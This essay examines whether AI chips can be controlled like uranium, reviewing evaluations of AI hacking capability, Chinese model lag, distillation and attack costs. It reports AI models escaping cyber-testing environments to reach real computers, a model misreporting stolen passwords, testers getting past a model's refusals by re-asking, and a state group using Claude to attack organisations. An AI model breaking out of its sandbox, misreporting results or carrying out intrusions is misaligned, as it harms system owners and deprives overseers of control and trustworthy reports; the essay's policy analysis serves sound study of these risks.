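Less than 10% of the world's energy comes from nuclear power, and Horowitz and Kahn think nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is clearly weapons. AI's most common uses, by contrast, are likely to be commercial. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use, since a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. They see no such line for AI, because a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

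*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by the blogger thedavidsj, who claims to have played a leading role in advising the US government on chip controls, compares chips and uranium more precisely. It notes that large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but regulators can monitor the uranium without monitoring how people use electricity. With AI, the chips themselves have countless uses, so there is no earlier point at which to check them. The blogger spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous computations while protecting everybody else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

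Huang objects that the same logic would apply to electricity. This is a good reply to the claim that chips should be restricted simply because they contribute to hacking, since electricity and memory chips contribute too. But Huang himself says China has abundant energy, so withholding electricity would achieve nothing even if it were possible. The case for restricting AI chips has to rest on how hard they are to replace, as well as on the harm they help to do.

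Scott Alexander gives the best answer to the worry that chip controls would be intrusive. His Astral Codex Ten post defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Its rules would fall mainly on chip factories, their large customers and data centres. Phones and laptops contain nothing like an H100, which costs about $40,000. He compares the rules to those on addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers have to register with the government and accept inspections. A month's supply still costs $14, and most people never notice the system. Belfield's figures support him, since state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

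Alexander admits that Plan A has drawbacks. He guesses that chipmaking would go from average regulation to being one of the most heavily regulated industries. The plan would also ban training new open-weight models after 2030.

His answer works well for tracking chips. It is less useful for selling chips to China while making sure that nobody there uses them for hacking, because that requires telling one computation from another. Plan A would require data centres to prove what code they are running, but Ansari rates the technology for proving what a training run did among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he examined. An outright ban avoids this problem by stopping every use, but it denies chips to hospitals and universities as well as to hackers. Restrictions are still possible, but because chips have so many civilian uses, a ban would do more harm to civilians than a ban on uranium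 would, and conditions on a sale are harder to enforce.

### Borders and rented chips

Uranium is radioactive, which helps customs officers find it and inspectors confirm what it is. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips give off no such signal, so they are harder to detect at a port. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that chips, unlike uranium, can be designed to report on themselves. A chip could measure how long signals take to travel between it and several known landmarks. This would locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip could also be designed to need a new cryptographic licence periodically and stop working without one, or to be unable to connect to chips that aren't on an approved list.

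The group doesn't expect these features to be perfect or all to arrive soon. Ansari cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant meter for counting a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. He argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, because hardware that a determined state can't tamper with may be unattainable. In Congress, supporters of the Chip Security Act want location checks on exported chips. Chips don't emit radiation as uranium does, so monitoring them requires different equipment, but that isn't a reason to give up on controlling them.

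Developers can also use chips without owning them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. Sastry and colleagues note that renting is more common than owning. Power companies do something similar when they routinely pay foreign plants to enrich uranium for them. But an enrichment plant knows exactly what it has produced and has to ship it in a heavy container, whereas a cloud company may not know what its customer is computing, and the customer can send the resulting model weights home over the internet.

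A ban on chip sales that ignored renting would leave an obvious loophole. Officials could require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, although Ansari warns that a customer refused by one company can split the work among several others. One advantage of renting for the controlling country is that the chips stay where its laws apply. The owner can cut off a renter at any time but usually has no control over chips it has sold.

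### Chips go out of date

Highly enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely, while AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. Belfield counts this in favour of controls, since nobody can stockpile enough chips to stay competitive for long. A seller who stops deliveries will therefore hurt the buyer fairly soon, much as a fuel supplier can.

The ageing of chips matters most to a company trying to build the best model in the world. It matters less for hacking, because an old chip can still run a model that finds software flaws, though more slowly or at greater expense. Huang told Patel that developers had trained most of the models then in use on Hopper chips, the H100's generation, and that China's 7-nanometre chips were essentially equivalent to Hopper. If he is right, ageing chips make it harder for China to lead but won't take away a hacking capability it already has.

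### Weights can be copied

Model weights can be copied, and this weakens the comparison more than any other difference. A country that learns how to design a bomb still has to get the uranium, and Sastry and colleagues note that design information has often not been enough. A trained model is both the finished product and information, so anyone who steals or downloads the weights can skip the training and the chips it required.

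Klyman and Piliero point out that people tend to notice when reactors, centrifuges and scientists cross a border, but a file can cross unseen. They add that a user can cheaply remove the safety training from an openly released model by training it a little more on dangerous data.

If the model is the enriched product, governments might consider controlling access to it instead of the chips. An article in Lawfare objects that a deployed model "is not enriched uranium that can be physically contained" without consequences. Hundreds of millions of people rely on such models. When Washington shows it can cut off access overnight, foreign customers have a reason to look for another supplier, and Chinese open-weight models are the most readily available alternative.

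The best defence of chip controls is that even a copied AI model needs chips to run. An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks that much of what the controls can achieve is to reduce how much AI China can run. They could do this even if Chinese developers had copied every model they wanted. But Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy of a leading model might run on a few dozen chips, and no export control will keep China from having that many.

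Once the weights of a hacking model get out, withholding chips can't stop a rival from getting the model, though it might limit how many copies the rival can run at once. For people worried about cyberattacks, the purpose of a restriction then becomes limiting how much a rival can use the capability rather than denying it altogether, and the security of American weights becomes about as important as the destination of American chips.

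### Why the missing threshold matters most

Horowitz and Kahn's last objection is that nuclear weapons and AI give different kinds of advantage. With nuclear weapons, they write, "you either have them or you don't", and even one crude bomb changes how other countries behave. They argue that AI becomes more useful by degrees, as aircraft carriers and machine guns do. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but call the idea unproven.

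They use this against the nuclear comparison, and the criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that restricting chips is pointless. Huang told Patel that China had already passed the threshold. If hacking ability were all or nothing and China already had it, withholding chips would come too late. But if the ability grows by degrees, withholding chips could still slow it down. Patel's argument was stronger when he dropped the uranium comparison and said that any additional compute helps.

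But Patel's argument gives officials no point at which to stop restricting sales. If any additional compute helps China hack, that is a reason to block the first chip as much as the thousandth. Huang replied by asking Patel to acknowledge that any additional sale helps the American technology industry. Both statements are probably true, but they don't settle whether to allow a particular sale. Someone has to estimate how much harm the shipment would do and how much the sale is worth.

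Nuclear officials can avoid much of this work because the significant quantity gives them a threshold closely tied to a physical fact, even if the exact figure is debatable. No number of chips can provide a similar threshold for a rule about hacking, for three reasons.

- **Quantity can make up for quality.** No amount of 4% reactor fuel will make a bomb until someone enriches it further. The American rules on chips also set limits on performance, but a developer can link together a larger number of weaker chips that fall under the limit. This costs more and wastes electricity, and it doesn't always work well, but there is no point at which it becomes physically impossible.
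- **The amount needed keeps falling.** A uranium bomb needs about as much uranium-235 as it did decades ago. Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of AI capability with less compute every year, so a limit that was right for a dangerous hacking model in April 2026 would soon be too generous.
- **The same compute can produce different skills.** Two developers could spend equal amounts of compute, one on a model that writes advertisements and the other on a model that finds zero-days. Uranium enriched to 90% is weapons-grade whatever its owner intends.

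Regulators already use compute thresholds for AI models. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Belfield defends such thresholds as a stand-in for what a model can do. Regulating capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn of them only after the developer has trained the model, and sometimes only after its release. He wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest models.

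Raising the compute threshold over time makes sense if the aim is to inspect the newest models. Ansari points out that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon catches far more models than its designers intended. A threshold for dangerous hacking skill would instead have to fall as algorithms improved, because developers would keep finding ways to reach that skill with less compute. A single threshold therefore can't serve both aims.

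Compute thresholds for training also don't cover the chips that run a finished model. A developer could stay below any training limit, copy someone else's weights and run them on a hundred thousand chips. Patel's fear of a million AI hackers is mostly about running models, which the EU's training threshold does not cover.

Governments can restrict chips without a perfect measure, since they already restrict many things whose harm increases gradually. But those who want to restrict chips because of hacking can't take their threshold from nuclear policy, as they could if a chip were like a kilogram of uranium. In June 2026 Huang told Fortune (2026) that before setting export controls "you have to be very specific about the risk that you're concerned about". He has an obvious interest in making that test hard to pass, but the demand is reasonable. To meet it, officials would have to start by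 measuring what AI systems can do to other people's computers.

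## What offensive cyber capability is and what AI systems can now do

Offensive cyber capability covers the three skills usually needed to break into an organisation's computers. The attacker finds a flaw in software the organisation uses, turns it into a working attack, called an exploit, and then moves through the network from the first computer to whatever is worth stealing or damaging. These skills are worth considering separately because AI systems haven't improved at them equally, and because an attacker with a stolen password may not need a flaw or an exploit.

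### Finding flaws

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, had the model search real software for zero-days, flaws that nobody had written about yet. They didn't use known flaws because the model may have read about those in training. They gave it the source code of each program on a machine cut off from the internet.

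Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

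The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major online video service relies on. Automated tools and human reviewers had missed it. But the researchers thought the flaw would be hard to exploit, so counting flaws alone can overstate the danger.

When Anthropic published these results in April, more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so it withheld the details, and outsiders couldn't check most of its claims. Anthropic hired security professionals to review 198 of the reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This suggests that the flaws were mostly real, but it isn't evidence that an older model would have missed them.

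The best models already scored close to the maximum on existing benchmarks for finding flaws in source code, so in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) the research group Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had published. In April 2026 the total was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above that level.

The flaws that Mythos Preview found may reflect heavy spending as well as a leap in capability. Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their software with the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found just one low-severity flaw in curl, heavily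 audited data-transfer software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI scanners.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already very good too. It has improved more clearly at avoiding false alarms and identifying which flaws are serious. These improvements could matter a lot to an attacker whose skilled staff have limited time to check the model's findings.

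### Turning a flaw into a working attack

The improvement in writing exploits is much clearer. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous leading model, tried several hundred times to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Firefox's makers had already fixed these flaws in the next version, so the exploits didn't threaten anyone who had updated.

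In another test, researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst result from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets.

Anthropic didn't train the model specifically to do this. The researchers attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, any developer who builds a good enough programming model will also build one that can hack, even without intending to. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at writing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for giving it to selected defenders first.

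These are a company's results for its own product, but Epoch AI's outside check supports them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. On that trend, a model with this score would have arrived around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

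One of these benchmarks, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The testers describe each flaw to the model and award up to 16 points for how much control it gains. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, and a model scores only if it manages to run code of its own choosing.

ExploitBench soon became too easy, and OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on it. But according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39% on a newer version that uses flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The 39% is probably the better guide to what the model could do against current software, since it had less chance to learn about recent flaws during training.

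Attackers don't need zero-days if their targets are slow to install updates, because they can use flaws that the software maker has already announced and fixed. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Firefox and Windows flaws that became public in January and February 2026. The model could turn them into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). An organisation that takes a month to install an update would be exposed for most of that month.

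It is less clear how much skill the user still needs. Anthropic engineers with no security training left Mythos Preview working overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early users outside the company found that good results still depended on people directing the model and checking its work. Both accounts are believable, since producing one exploit is a much smaller job than running a whole operation.

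### Carrying an intrusion through a network

An exploit may get an attacker into only one computer. To test whether AI models can do the rest of an attack, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full takeover has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished in six of ten attempts and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in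 three of ten.

The network in The Last Ones had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted route for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken through the range in every run they completed.

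GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

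The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching it, so the test couldn't show whether the models would have escaped notice. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that, although the models had no passwords, they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. AISI still considers the result a minimum estimate of the models' ability, because passing one test doesn't show the limit of what a model can do.

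*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, gives a reason for caution. The model scored 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy didn't require evasion because nobody was watching. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though it still thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

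OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, and AISI said its results supported this. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. This threshold is probably the closest equivalent in hacking to the IAEA's significant quantity, but it describes what a model can do and can't be converted into a number of chips.

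### Attacks on real computers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

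The attackers used an American model that Anthropic ran for them over the internet. They needed no advanced chips of their own, so a ban on selling chips to China would not have stopped them. Anthropic could stop them by closing their accounts.

Some incidents in the summer of 2026 were accidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computers outside the test. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI's case appears to be the one in which its model exploited computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI said that its then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

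The American security firm Frontier Security found that Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had also broken out of a cyber-testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

Deliberate attacks increased more slowly than many people feared. In early November, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, with more than a thousand patches in a month for the Linux kernel alone. But experts had seen no corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

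Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Both statements can be true, because some attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The agency stressed that none of the exploited weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One of these packages, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

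CEPA, a think tank, argues that the main effect of Mythos is to make hacking cheaper, and that the states that lead in signals intelligence have probably had similar abilities for years. If so, such a model adds less to the Chinese government's abilities than to a criminal gang's. The government could still gain a good deal, because even a large spy agency has to choose which targets are worth its hackers' time.

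### How far behind Chinese models are

AISI estimates the gap by finding the American model with the most similar results and comparing the release dates. Its first analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), covered two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. Each model attempted 70 individual tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and then The Last Ones.

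On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added results for Moonshot's newest model on three new ranges with stronger security.

| Chinese model | Test | American model with similar results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Individual tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
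| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Individual tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months |

The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and narrowed to four to seven months by July 2026. AISI thinks it has broadly held since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro still trails the best American models, since it matched an American model from June and did not complete AISI's hardest range.

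The gap looked wider in another test. In July, AISI and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The tests included ExploitBench. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A percentage score doesn't translate directly into a lag in months, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only about three months later.

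The testers could compare only models they had access to. The Chinese government could have a better model that it hasn't disclosed, and American companies often use their models internally before releasing them.

The December result bears on the argument between Patel and Huang. In April, Patel asked what would happen if a Chinese company could train a model like Mythos, and Huang answered that China was already past whatever threshold Patel had in mind. By October a Chinese company had trained such a model, at least judging by attacks on simulated networks. If Huang meant that China already had one in April, the tests don't support him, because GLM-5.2, released in June, stalled on The Last Ones about where Opus 4.5 had. He may have been right if he meant that China had enough compute to train one, although the tests don't show which chips Moonshot used or when it got them.

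Chinese open-weight models are also easier to misuse than American closed ones. AISI had to test Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled, but Moonshot's public version of Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. Kimi's successful runs cost about $42 each, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Since November, anyone with suitable chips has been able to download the weights and run the model privately.

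### How the harm compares with a nuclear weapon

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people. NotPetya, often called the most destructive cyberattack so far, spread from Ukraine in 2017 and wiped computers around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, but nobody has shown that it killed anyone. AI could make such attacks worse. foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that some people think a model like Mythos could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while others call it overhyped. An attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people, but no test or incident so far suggests that an AI hacker could do what a nuclear weapon does to a city.

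No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments and criminals break into computers every day. A nuclear comparison exaggerates the worst case and gives little sense of how often a hacking capability would be used. The relevant harm for a decision about chip sales is probably many thefts and disruptions, with some chance of a disaster.

Much of the harm from a cyberattack can be undone, unlike the harm from a nuclear explosion. A company with good backups can restore its systems, and once it installs a patch, that particular exploit stops working. But a victim can't take back stolen secrets, and a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. A nuclear arsenal is easier to get rid of than published weights, as South Africa showed when it dismantled its bombs.

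It is also harder to tell who is responsible for a cyberattack than for a missile launch, which satellites can detect and locate within moments. The American and British governments took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia's military for the NotPetya attack. AI could make attributing an attack easier or harder, depending on where the model runs. Anthropic could trace the 2025 campaign because it had records of the attackers using its service, but no company has such records when attackers run an open-weight model on their own chips.

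Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to retaliate against. A government that can't be confident of identifying a hacker will deter attacks less effectively by threatening punishment, so it has more reason to limit attackers' means in advance. That supports restricting chip sales, but only if a shortage of chips would limit the attacks.

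## How much a supply of chips adds to that capability

Huang and Patel's main factual disagreement was whether a shortage of chips is holding back China's hackers. Huang said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane amount" of compute and that China already had more than the amount needed. Patel said he wasn't proposing a threshold, because any additional compute helps.

### Why both claims could be true

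Huang was talking about whether China can reach a fixed level of ability, while Patel was talking about how soon it gets there and how many copies of the model it can run afterwards. A country with enough chips to train a model like Mythos could still do more hacking with twice as many. When Patel said that better chips mean more compute and therefore better models, Huang first replied that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, then said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

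Huang's claim, even if true, doesn't refute Patel's. But Patel's claim doesn't establish how much the chips help, since "helps" could mean that China gets a dangerous model a day sooner or a year sooner.

Testing Huang's claim would require knowing how much compute Anthropic used and how much a Chinese developer can assemble for one training run. The best confirmation would be a Chinese model that was developed using only Chinese-made chips, without copying American models, and that hacks as well as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably hacks well enough, but AISI's tests can't show which chips Moonshot used, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of copying Claude.

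To test Patel's claim, a developer could train the same design several times with different amounts of compute and measure how well each version hacks. A company that ran this experiment would have little reason to publish the results. Some indirect evidence is that Chinese companies pay for Nvidia's chips and, according to Patel, their founders say a shortage of compute is holding them back. The founders presumably know what they need to build and sell good models, but that doesn't show how much more compute would improve hacking.

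### How much compute it takes to train a model like Mythos

No reliable public figure exists for the compute used to train Mythos Preview. The nearest estimates are for older Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 operations to train, based on comments that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and thinks the true figure could be between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, which it labels speculative. Mythos Preview is reportedly larger than the Opus models.

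These figures are easier to judge as numbers of chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If a training run achieves 40% of that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Training Opus 4 would then have taken about 4.3 million chip-days, or 50,000 H100s for three months. If Mythos Preview took ten times as much compute, Anthropic would have needed 500,000 H100s for the same period.

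By Patel's figures, Huawei's 910C has between a third and half of the H200's performance. The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100, so China would need 100,000 to 150,000 of Huawei's chips at the lower estimate and 1 to 1.5 million at the higher one. CSIS estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips of all kinds by the end of 2025. At the lower estimate, Huang is probably right that China had plenty. At the higher one, the amount needed would not be mundane, because a single developer would have to link up between a fifth and a third of the country's chips for three months.

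Developing a model also takes more compute than its final training run, because developers use a lot on experiments and failed runs. Huang's claim is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without Anthropic's figures.

### Better algorithms lower the amount

Huang's strongest argument may have been about algorithms. He said that hardware progress alone now brings gains of about 25% a year, while better computer science can still bring a tenfold improvement. One of his examples was the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model to process each piece of text. He added that Chinese researchers develop very smart algorithms because they are short of compute. If he is right, China will eventually be able to train a model like Mythos even without another Nvidia chip.

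In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of better algorithms and hardware. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability as training gets cheaper. The performance effect is that every developer can build a better model with the compute it already has. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new abilities first, which gives governments time to prepare before others reach them.

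A rough calculation shows how this bears on Patel's claim. Suppose a rival has 1/k of the leader's compute, and that both learn about new algorithms at the same time. Let g be the factor by which the rival's compute grows each year, and r the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The rival reaches the leader's present level after t years, where (g·r)^t = k. So:

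t = ln k / ln(g·r)

Compute for training leading models has been doubling about every six months, so let g be 4, and assume r is 3. If China has a tenth of America's compute, as Patel said, it would be 11 months behind. If it has a third, which is closer to the ratio of chips CSIS found, it would be about five months behind. Huang also told Patel that the United States had 100 times more compute than anywhere else. That would put China 22 months behind, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that China has plenty.

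Under these assumptions, each doubling of China's compute brings its next model forward by about 3.3 months. Patel is therefore right that there is no threshold, but each further shipment of the same size saves less time. If China has 100,000 chips, another 100,000 brings the model forward by 3.3 months, and it takes 200,000 more to gain the next 3.3 months.

The calculation leaves out secrecy about algorithms and differences in skill, and it assumes that one developer has all of a country's compute. AISI's measured lag of four to seven months fits a ratio of three to one, but it could also fit ten to one if Chinese developers were saving time in some other way, as Anthropic says they are.

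### Distillation

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, saves the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that this is common and often legitimate, since companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

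In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated at the Aspen Security Forum in July that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China in leading models, and that it could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation. He added that Anthropic was closing accounts involved in distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week", as reported by Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

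If Chhabra is right, distillation has halved the American lead. By the calculation above, China would have to multiply its compute several times to gain as much. But it is hard to know how far ahead the United States would have been without distillation, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

The Chinese response came in Global Times, a state newspaper. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is a standard technique in the industry. Both points may be fair, but neither is a denial that the campaigns took place.

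American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September. Anthropic has separately named seven laboratories. None of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

Training on the copied answers takes very little compute. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and as a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. Suppose Alibaba's 29 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, and the model learning from them used 50 billion weights for each token. The training would take about 9 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the estimate for Opus 4. A hundred H100s could do it in less than a month.

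No plausible limit on chips would prevent that step. But distillation works best on a model that is already good, and building that model still takes a lot of compute. This may be why Anthropic uses its complaints about distillation to argue for tighter chip controls, although checking who its customers are would address the problem more directly.

Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so ordinary fake accounts couldn't have reached it. Its hacking skill could still spread through distillation, because Anthropic's researchers thought that skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A competitor could copy much of the coding ability from Claude's public models without asking them about hacking. Anthropic warns that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

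### Downloading or stealing a finished model

A hacker who can download a good enough model doesn't need to train anything. In July AISI described the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, after which similar abilities may be available without the same safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mainly when they involved reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). The testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

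Open-weight models both weaken and strengthen the case for restricting chips. A restriction does nothing about models already available, because their training is finished. But Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, and slowing their training would also delay the next free model that criminals in other countries could use for hacking.

Theft would give an attacker a closed model in the same way. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Many people already had access to those weights, so the leak isn't good evidence of how easily a spy could steal a model from a guarded data centre. A successful spy would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

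### How many attacks 1,000 chips could run

Once someone has a model, more chips let them make more attempts on the same target or attack more targets at once. Repeated attempts can matter a lot. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, and one run found the 27-year-old flaw. But extra running time can't always make up for a weaker model, as AISI found with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, but it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 only until step 11.

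GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, which can be used to estimate how many attacks a stock of chips could support. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, $168 rents one chip for 61 hours. A thousand chips running all year supply 8.76 million chip-hours, enough for about 143,000 attacks.

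The newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour to rent in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip and hourly price | Most chip-hours per attack | Attacks per year from 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.74 | 61 | 143,000 |
| H100 at $3.53 | 48 | 184,000 |
| B200 at $9.52 | 18 | 496,000 |

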